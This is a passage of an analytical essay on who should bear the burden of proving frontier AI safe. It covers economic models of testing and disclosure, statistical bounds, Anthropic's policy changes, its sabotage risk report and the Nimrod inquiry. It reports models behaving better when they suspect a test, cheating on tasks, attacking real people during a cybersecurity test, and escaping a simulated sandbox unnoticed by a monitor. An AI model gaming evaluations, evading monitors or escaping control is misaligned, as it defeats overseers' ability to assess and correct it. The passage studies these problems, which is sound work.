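Under a strict default-release rule, a developer can release a model that nobody has tested. Testing can only hurt its chance of release, because it brings a 9.5% chance of an alarm that blocks the release. Under the proof-first rule, an untested model stays unreleased, so the developer benefits from testing, which gives it a 46% chance of a clear result. In the model by Henry and colleagues, an unregulated firm introduces its product immediately and never withdraws it.

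Real developers test their models anyway. They want to improve their products and avoid scandals and lawsuits, and many have promised in their safety frameworks to test. Under a default-release rule, these motives have to outweigh the advantage of not knowing whether a model is dangerous.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger when no law requires documentation. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting such concerns in writing, such as in an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw.

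Requiring companies to publish what they find can lead them to investigate less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compare firms that must disclose what they learn about their products' risks with firms that may choose not to. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once the information exists, but firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad news. California's disclosure law could have this effect, although it also requires large developers to follow the testing plans in their own frameworks. A proof-first rule counteracts the problem because a developer without results can't release its model.

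Competition gives developers another reason not to report danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a laboratory with verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning would help defenders prepare, but it would also reveal how far the laboratory's research had progressed, and a rival might speed up in response. In the model, more advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to set off a race. If this is right, a rule that depends on someone reporting evidence of danger works least well for the most advanced developers, which have the most to report.

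A proof-first rule gives a developer with an unclear result a reason to keep investigating. Suppose developers run a second, independent round of tests on all 445 unclear models, with the same error rates as before. About 202 of the 405 safe models now come out clear, as do four of the 40 dangerous ones. Across both rounds, developers release about 652 safe models and 14 dangerous ones. If they had instead graded half of the unclear results as clear, they would also have released about 652 safe models, but 30 dangerous ones.

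| How developers treat unclear results | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Net benefit at L = 20B | Net benefit at L = 5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release them all (default-release rule) | 50 | 855 | −145B | 605B |
| Hold them all back (proof-first rule) | 10 | 450 | 250B | 400B |
| Grade half of them as clear | 30 | 652 | 52B | 502B |
| Test once more and release those that come out clear | 14 | 652 | 372B | 582B |

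These totals don't include the cost of the extra tests and the delay. They are also right only if the second round doesn't repeat the first round's mistakes, as it would if, say, the model recognised both sets of tests. Even so, the comparison shows that the incentive to investigate depends on someone being able to refuse a weak argument. A developer that grades its own work can respond to an unclear result by paying for more research or by judging its existing research more generously. Either could get the model released, and the second costs nothing.

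### How demanding the evaluator should be

Asking for more evidence does not always produce more research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research and an evaluator that decides whether to approve the product. Both start with the same estimate of the chance that the product is good, and each new finding is public and raises or lowers that estimate. The applicant profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, so it is willing to approve only if the chance that the product is good exceeds a minimum. In the notation used above, that minimum is L/(B + L), or 95.2% when L = 20B.

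The applicant keeps researching until the estimate reaches the approval standard or falls so low that more research is no longer worth its cost. A higher standard raises both stopping points. Approval is worth the same but takes more research to get, so the applicant gives up sooner after bad results. A stricter evaluator therefore approves fewer bad products but also loses more good ones, including some that just had unlucky early results.

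Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing power between the two sides:

- The applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops its research as soon as the evaluator is just willing to approve, so this arrangement has the lowest standard.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more. The standard is at its highest, and applicants give up earliest.
- The evaluator can announce a standard in advance and keep to it. It does best by choosing one lower than it would insist on if it could keep asking, because the easier target persuades applicants to continue.

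Both sides do at least as well with an announced standard as with open-ended demands. For AI, this suggests that a proof-first rule should specify what evidence will be enough before testing begins. A reviewer who can always ask for another study could discourage the research the rule was meant to encourage.

If research is free and delay does no harm, an announced standard removes both kinds of error, while the single request leads to too many bad approvals. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the single request produces the larger total benefit for applicant and evaluator together. That result offers little support for letting developers grade their own models, because even with the single request, the research is public and an independent evaluator can still say no.

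Henry and colleagues add the possibility of withdrawing a product after release. They find that approval should be lenient when a good product would bring the public large benefits that the firm cannot collect, because such a firm already has too little reason to pay for testing. When those benefits are small, firms test too many poor prospects, and making firms pay for harm discourages this better than a tougher standard does. The argument for leniency is weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe before anyone withdrew it.

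Economists disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) finds that a well-placed burden of proof reduces the cost of getting information to the court. This favours placing the burden on AI developers, which know most about their models. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) instead treats lawsuits as a way of influencing how people behave beforehand. It argues that when a dispute is about one side's conduct, placing the burden on the other side gives the first side the strongest incentive to behave well. This argument fits a lawsuit over a developer's past carelessness better than a release decision, where the main question is what the model will do next.

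### Developers that know their model is dangerous

Henry and Ottaviani assume that the applicant knows no more than the evaluator when research begins. A developer may know more, because it has watched its model through months of training. It may suspect that the model is dangerous but hope that the formal tests will miss the problem.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses a drug example to show how a test that looks strict can fail when approval is profitable enough. A company pays $10 million for a trial, which an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing and an effective one an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to earn back only $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million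 and applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs approved by the same test would then be useless. Cutting a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.5% would make applying with one unprofitable again.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, gives the general condition. An applicant with a bad product stays away if its chance of approval is lower than the cost of the test divided by the profit from approval. A 5% test can make sense for a regulator that counts a wrong approval as 19 times worse than a wrong rejection, but Tetenov thinks that ratio is rather large for many problems. Deterring bad applicants can justify the same strictness without such an extreme view of harm. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the ratio of cost to profit at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, so a 5% test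 would be strict enough to deter applicants with bad products in an average case.

In the 1,000-model example, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of a clear result. If release is worth $1 billion, a developer that knows its model is dangerous will still submit it unless testing costs more than $100 million. When developers grade half of the unclear results as clear, the chance of release rises to 30%, and testing would have to cost more than $300 million to deter that developer. Self-grading therefore lets through more of the dangerous models that developers submit and gives developers more reason to submit them.

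The figure of 100 dangerous models should therefore change with the rule. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study how an approval threshold affects both who applies and how often the regulator makes each kind of mistake, and they check their model against data on drug approvals. A proof-first rule that deterred some developers from submitting dangerous models would prevent more harm than the example suggests. This effect would be weaker for frontier AI if developers are often as unsure about their models as everyone else, because a developer who doesn't know a model is dangerous has less reason to withhold it.

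An evaluator can also discourage bluffing by tying the reward to the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues propose licences that cap the applicant's earnings so that a bad product cannot be expected to earn more than its test costs. If testing a model costs $50 million, a clear result could allow the developer to earn up to $300 million, and an unclear one could allow a limited release worth up to $50 million. On average, a dangerous model would earn at most $30 million from its 10% chance of a clear result and $20 million from its 40% chance of an unclear one, which together only cover the cost of the test. A safe model could earn $172.5 million on average. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends this approach to experiments that the applicant can adjust as results come in.

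Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply similar licences to AI. They write that when a regulator has to prove a violation, providers' private knowledge gives them "considerable room to evade compliance requirements", and that policymakers have therefore called for moving the burden of proof to providers. But they prove that even with the burden moved, licences of this kind can keep out all the bad providers and keep in all the good ones only if any random mixture of failing models also fails.

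A checklist of separate limits usually violates that condition. Suppose a regulator allows at most 6% dangerous answers about biology and 6% about hacking. One model gives 10% dangerous answers about biology and none about hacking, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random would average 5% on each measure and pass, though neither model would be any safer. The regulator could tighten the limits to exclude such mixtures, but it would then reject some providers that meet the original limits. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments on fairness and on models that rely on irrelevant features of the data, not on catastrophic risks. But developers' safety frameworks also set a separate threshold for each risk.

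## How strong the argument must be

Once developers bear the burden of proof, the standard of proof determines how many models the rule stops. In the example of 1,000 models, if developers must show that a model's chance of being dangerous is below 10%, models with unclear results pass, so the rule changes nothing. If the limit is 5%, only models with clear results pass, and if it is 1%, no model passes.

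Developers could end the ban by retesting the models that came out clear. If each round's errors were independent, a model with two clear results would have a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, and about 225 of the 900 safe models would get two clear results. A strict standard is therefore a ban only while developers have no affordable way to gather evidence that meets it. People disagree about whether such evidence exists for frontier models.

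### The ban objection

The sceptics who equated a duty to prove safety with a ban on AI development accepted such duties in some fields. They argued that the duty makes sense when engineers already know that some designs are safe, because a manufacturer can then show that it used one of them. Frontier models have no designs that anyone knows to be safe.

They also doubted that a looser reading would help. A regulator that wanted to approve some models might settle for a document thousands of pages long, which would favour large companies with compliance departments without making their models safer. Or it might demand proof of something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

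Supporters answered that developers would have to provide evidence that a model is safe but would not have to be certain of it. Criminal courts convict people without being certain of their guilt, and the risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues proposed also allows some risk.

This answers the literal objection but not the worry about paperwork, because even weak support can count as "evidence". A useful standard must be strict enough to stop dangerous models and loose enough to let safe ones pass. In the example, any limit between 2.2% and 9% would separate the models with clear results from those with unclear ones. That range exists only because the tests partly distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. If they did not, any standard would pass the same share of dangerous models as safe ones.

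### Standards in numbers and in words

The proposed numerical standards differ in size and in what they measure. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Some safety researchers have discussed a "high-assurance" safety case for very powerful AI. In one version, a company would have to show that its AI systems have less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the company's lifetime.

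The second limit, 0.25%, is much looser. Spread over 25 years, it is about 1 in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the limit in the sketch, and it applies to a far worse event. The sketch's limit, a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, amounts to one expected death every 10,000 years. If an existential catastrophe killed half of the world's eight billion people, a 0.25% chance of it would amount to 10 million expected deaths. The 0.25% figure was a guess at the risk most people might accept, given that delay has downsides too. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths.

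Developers may be unable to meet even the looser limit. Suppose that within a few years a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It would have to protect the model's weights against the most determined efforts of the most capable states, which is widely thought to be very difficult. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own from its developer. If all the evidence from training and behaviour looked favourable, a researcher might put the chance of scheming at 3%. To get the risk down to 0.25%, a twelfth of that, the company would need further evidence, for example that its safeguards would stop a scheming model.

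The sceptics who make this argument do not oppose safety cases in principle. They expect a company that could not make the case to continue anyway, because a pause might last for years and the company might lose its place at the frontier. Some think a relatively careful company would be right to continue. Raising the limit to 5% would make scheming easier to deal with, but the company would probably still need the same security.

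Developers usually state their own standards in words. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and its alignment test results each make such misalignment "unlikely". What it knows about the models' training, and its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

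Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they are largely independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model has hidden misalignment, and takes "unlikely" to mean 15% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 30%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, they lower the chance of hidden misalignment to about 0.6%. If all four depend on the same observations, the chance stays near 15%, though either figure could be called "very unlikely".

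Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety documents of major AI releases, thinks such judgements are informal in practice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, sees that the new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. But Anthropic had not made clear what higher score on the biology tests would have crossed the threshold.

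Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each danger threshold. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify "strong" or "significantly". It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

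A standard can be workable even if it is stated in words rather than numbers. Criminal courts use "beyond reasonable doubt" without an official probability, but a jury decides whether the prosecutor has met it. A developer that interprets "strong" for its own model can adjust the standard after seeing the results.

### Why safety takes more evidence than danger

Showing that a model is safe takes many good results and a reason to think the tests resemble real use, whereas a single bad result can be enough to show that it is dangerous.

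Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of runs, where a failure might be giving a user real help with a weapon. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which that chance would be below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives an upper bound of about

p = 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the model could still fail once in every 100 runs. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure. By contrast, if a model fails once in 100 runs, testers have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 300.

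Testers could not verify the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues by counting test runs without a failure. Suppose people give the model a billion tasks a year and any one of them could lead to the catastrophe. The chance per task would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁶, and testers would need 3 × 10¹⁶ runs without a failure to show that, which is equal to 30 million years of use.

A developer can reduce the number of tests it needs by dividing the safety claim into parts. Suppose an attacker has to get past two safeguards, and 300 tests of each without a failure show that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, both fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. The developer then needs 600 tests instead of 30,000, although its confidence in the combined figure is closer to 90% than 95%. But if a trick that defeats one safeguard also defeats the other, an attacker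 could succeed as often as once in 100 attempts.

An inability argument can similarly avoid the need for huge samples. If a model cannot carry out an essential step in making a weapon, it will not do so in a billion runs. But the developer has to be sure that its testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model was not hiding it.

### When models suspect a test

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests. That assumption has become harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the problem. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

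A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of a test affected what its models did. An investigator reviewed transcripts of automated tests using interpretability tools, which give information about a model's internal states, and a judge then scored them. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether, or how much, this made the model behave better or worse.

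*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

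If the same ratio held for rarer and more serious failures, a model would fail about five times as often in real use as in tests it recognised as tests. After 30,000 clean runs, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use would then be about 1 in 2,000, not 1 in 10,000. Developers would need about 146,000 clean runs to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

A model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test would be harder still to assess. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only 1,200 of the 30,000 clean runs would be informative, and the bound would be 1 in 400. If it recognised every test, testers would learn nothing about its behaviour in real use, however many clean runs they collected. A developer that relies on clean runs therefore has to show that its model does not behave like this, even though nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 does.

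*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model suspects a simulation. The paper studает an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026 during which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

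If a model appears to detect that it is being tested, critics have a reason to discount its good results, but its bad results still count against it. This makes the developer's task harder under a rule that requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

Developers could collect evidence from real use instead, perhaps by releasing a model to a few customers first, but they would then have to notice the failures. In one AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version without safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to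 try. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide. But if a monitor misses half of all failures, developers need twice as many clean runs to support the same claim.

### How Anthropic dropped its affirmative case

Anthropic once promised to make an affirmative case for safety at a particular threshold, but withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. The idea entered its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0 in October 2024. Anthropic would make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its danger thresholds, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance.

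In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI that automates AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company would then have to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 2.2 kept this requirement.

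On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, so the duty did not apply. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this doubt, it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

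Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic merged the two research thresholds into one, close to the higher of the two, and dropped its commitment to write the affirmative case. Instead, it recommended a "strong argument" at that threshold for the whole industry. It also removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

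The recommendation is demanding. A developer should argue that its models will not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should make a similar argument about malicious employees with full access, and argue that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI may by then be doing much of the analysis, the developer should also consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

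Anthropic kept two conditional commitments for models that cross the threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments, it will match their overall level of risk reduction or delay. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close in capability and one of them cannot make a strong argument.

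The new threshold is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Within nine months, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

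The threshold was numerical, but it was still not easy to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

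Now that it has met the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with external review. It has to make a strong argument before continuing only if one of the two conditions applies. Version 2.2 would have required an affirmative case once a model crossed the lower threshold, which the company no longer uses. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as the newest on a policy page updated on 2 December 2026.

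### Marginal risk

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every frontier developer, so if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

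The policy therefore allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and an oversight trust must also approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role.

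How well the argument works depends on the type of risk. Suppose six companies have similar models, and any one model on its own would create a 1% yearly chance that terrorists use it in an attack. If terrorists refused by one company could use another's model, withdrawing any single model would leave the chance at 1%. Each company could truthfully claim that its marginal risk was close to zero, even though the six companies together had created the whole risk.

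Suppose instead that each model has an independent 1% chance per year of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe. The six models together create a 5.9% risk, and withdrawing one lowers it to 4.9%. A company's marginal risk is then nearly as large as the risk its model would pose alone, so the existence of competitors' models does little to justify releasing it. A company could also count the full risk from its own model even if a competitor's would have caused the same harm, just as two people who fire fatal shots at the same moment are both killers.

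Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but became more positive. They think the collective action problem is real, and they prefer honesty about it to promises that a company would not keep. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In their view, the new roadmap of safety goals and the risk reports partly make up for the lost commitments, though both still rely largely on the company's own account.

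Williams and Freund nevertheless expect that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments. They were less troubled than some critics because, since version 2.0, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. They also argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if regulation is the solution to the collective action problem.

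The collective action argument justifies refusing to promise a pause better than it justifies dropping the affirmative case. Writing the case would be a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and a company could publish it, admit that it fell short and continue anyway. Anthropic does some of this in its risk reports. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and to discuss whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry. In legal terms, it has kept much of its burden of producing evidence but loosened its burden of persuasion.

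Marginal-risk reasoning also requires a developer to know how capable and how well protected its competitors' models are. A developer knows much less about those models than about its own, so the comparison will often be unclear. Anthropic's two conditional commitments depend on the same knowledge, and neither holds a model back when the evidence about competitors is unclear.

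## When the developer writes the argument

A developer usually writes the safety argument for its own model because nobody else knows enough to do it. Suppose the argument depends on staff noticing if the model tampers with an experiment. The author has to find out which logs would record the tampering, which program reads those logs, whom it alerts, and how quickly that person could act. An outsider would have to ask the developer for each of these facts and might not know which ones to ask for.

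Writing the argument can also uncover problems, because the author has to check things that others take for granted. Anthropic's first attempt, in 2025, had both advantages, but the work was slow.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a report on its risk of sabotage at the end of October. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Samuel Bowman, who wrote the report with three colleagues, described the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The report took about six months to produce and is about 60 pages long. Bowman knew of no earlier document from a frontier developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for this kind of risk.

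*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was practice for the affirmative case that Anthropic's policy then required at a higher threshold. The company dropped that requirement four months later. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the model's release did not depend on the report's result. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues say they called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the risk they found, not arguing that it met a level set in advance.

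The team had planned to make three separate arguments: that Opus 4 was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that staff would catch it if it tried. According to Bowman, none of these worked well enough. Without monitoring, current models can do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that an unusual situation would occasionally make a model behave abnormally. No frontier developer had all the monitoring it would need to be sure of catching sabotage.

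The authors instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe and argued against each one separately, using a few dozen smaller claims. For each pathway, they asked how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. Then they judged how much reassurance they could take from the model's apparent lack of motive, from monitoring and from other obstacles. Four of the nine show how the answers varied:

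| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor safety research | Simple things, very often | Strong | Weak |
| Copying its own weights and running elsewhere | Difficult things, rarely | Moderate | Strong |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Simple things, rarely | Moderate | Weak |
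| Distorting decisions in a major government | Moderately difficult things, often | Strong | Moderate |

Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, because a single odd conversation might be enough to cause one, but it also considered them the furthest removed from a catastrophe. It judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and METR each reviewed the report and agreed with that judgment, though with some doubts about the arguments.

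Much of the evidence could only have come from inside the company. Anthropic explained that no critical part of its research ran on Claude alone, so it did not expect deliberately poor work by Claude to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment. It automatically filtered much of its training data, but not all. It also disclosed that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which weakens any argument that relies on reading that reasoning.

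The team spent most of the last few months asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. This required talking to hundreds of people. The team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine pathways. A standard checklist would probably have missed this problem, whose importance became clear only when someone traced how a particular kind of sabotage could succeed. The team also found that an interpretability method the company had not prioritised could strengthen part of the argument.

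However, Anthropic published the argument about five months after Opus 4 went on sale, too late to affect the release. The evidence was mostly from before 20 August. By the time of publication, the company had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it concluded that the argument covered neither. If a rule had required a safety argument about sabotage before release, Opus 4 would have had to wait for most of those months, and each later model that the argument did not cover would have needed a new one. Bowman expected later reports to be faster because they could build on the first.

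The authors also wrote after the release, so if they had concluded that the risk was unacceptable, their employer would have had to withdraw or restrict a model that customers were already using. Nothing suggests that this changed their conclusion, but it is a reason to ask how an author's position affects an argument.

### Setting out to show that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson pointed out that engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded. A safety analyst adds something by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the analysis mostly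 repeats what the designers have already thought of.

Even an honest author can have this bias, and moving the burden of proof to the developer does not remove it and may make it worse. A proof-first rule gives the developer a reason to investigate, as the earlier example of retesting unclear models showed. But the developer needs the investigation to produce a finished argument for safety, whereas a critic who had to prove danger would at least be looking for it.

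Anthropic's pilot partly followed Leveson's advice, because its authors started from ways the model could cause harm. But they also chose which ways to consider, and kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out the nine pathways on it would rule out sabotage more broadly.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects to this step in Anthropic's August 2026 report, which has a similar list. If a company names eight dangers and has worked on those eight, its success with them reveals little about dangers it did not anticipate. The list would be better evidence if the company had prepared its defences without knowing what was on it. The August list keeps eight of the original nine pathways and omits leaks, which Anthropic had been least able to rule out in 2025. That omission may be justified, since leaks were also the furthest from a catastrophe, but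 it shows how much the developer's choice of dangers can affect the result.

### The Nimrod safety case

Leveson's worry came true in the case of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called the accident the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

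The aircraft had a safety case, as British regulations had required for military aircraft since September 2002. The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was finished in March 2005, about a year and a half before the crash.

Three organisations had a part in it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary, which describes what each of them did:

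- BAE Systems, a defence company, wrote the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One hazard with both labels was a catastrophic fire started by a hot air duct near the fuel system. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
- The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod had given the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. It signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. In the third phase, it assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable".
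- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and then signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

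This assumption reversed the burden of proof again, without anyone changing the rule. The people who signed the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, so they treated open hazards as unfinished paperwork. Someone who assumed it was unsafe until shown otherwise would have stopped at an open hazard that could destroy it. The company had not met its burden of proof, because it left so many hazards unresolved, but nobody with the power to reject the case treated this as a reason to do so.

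The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during in-flight refuelling, and British Aerospace did not permanently fit the refuelling equipment until about 1989. Roughly half of the record therefore provided no evidence about the aircraft in its final form. A more recent warning came in November 2004, when a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished.

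BAE responded to the inquiry by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel is uncertain, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it, and the duct was the hazard that the safety case had misjudged.

Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He wanted the ministry to write safety cases itself, make them more focused and rename them "risk cases". He also blamed years of reorganisation and pressure to cut costs, so a better-run ministry might have done better under the same rule. Still, the people who had to argue that the Nimrod was safe got their argument accepted, and the process didn't make anyone examine the duct properly.

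### Writing the argument before the design is fixed

Both the Nimrod safety case and Anthropic's pilot concerned systems that people were already using. Some safety engineers think this is the main mistake.

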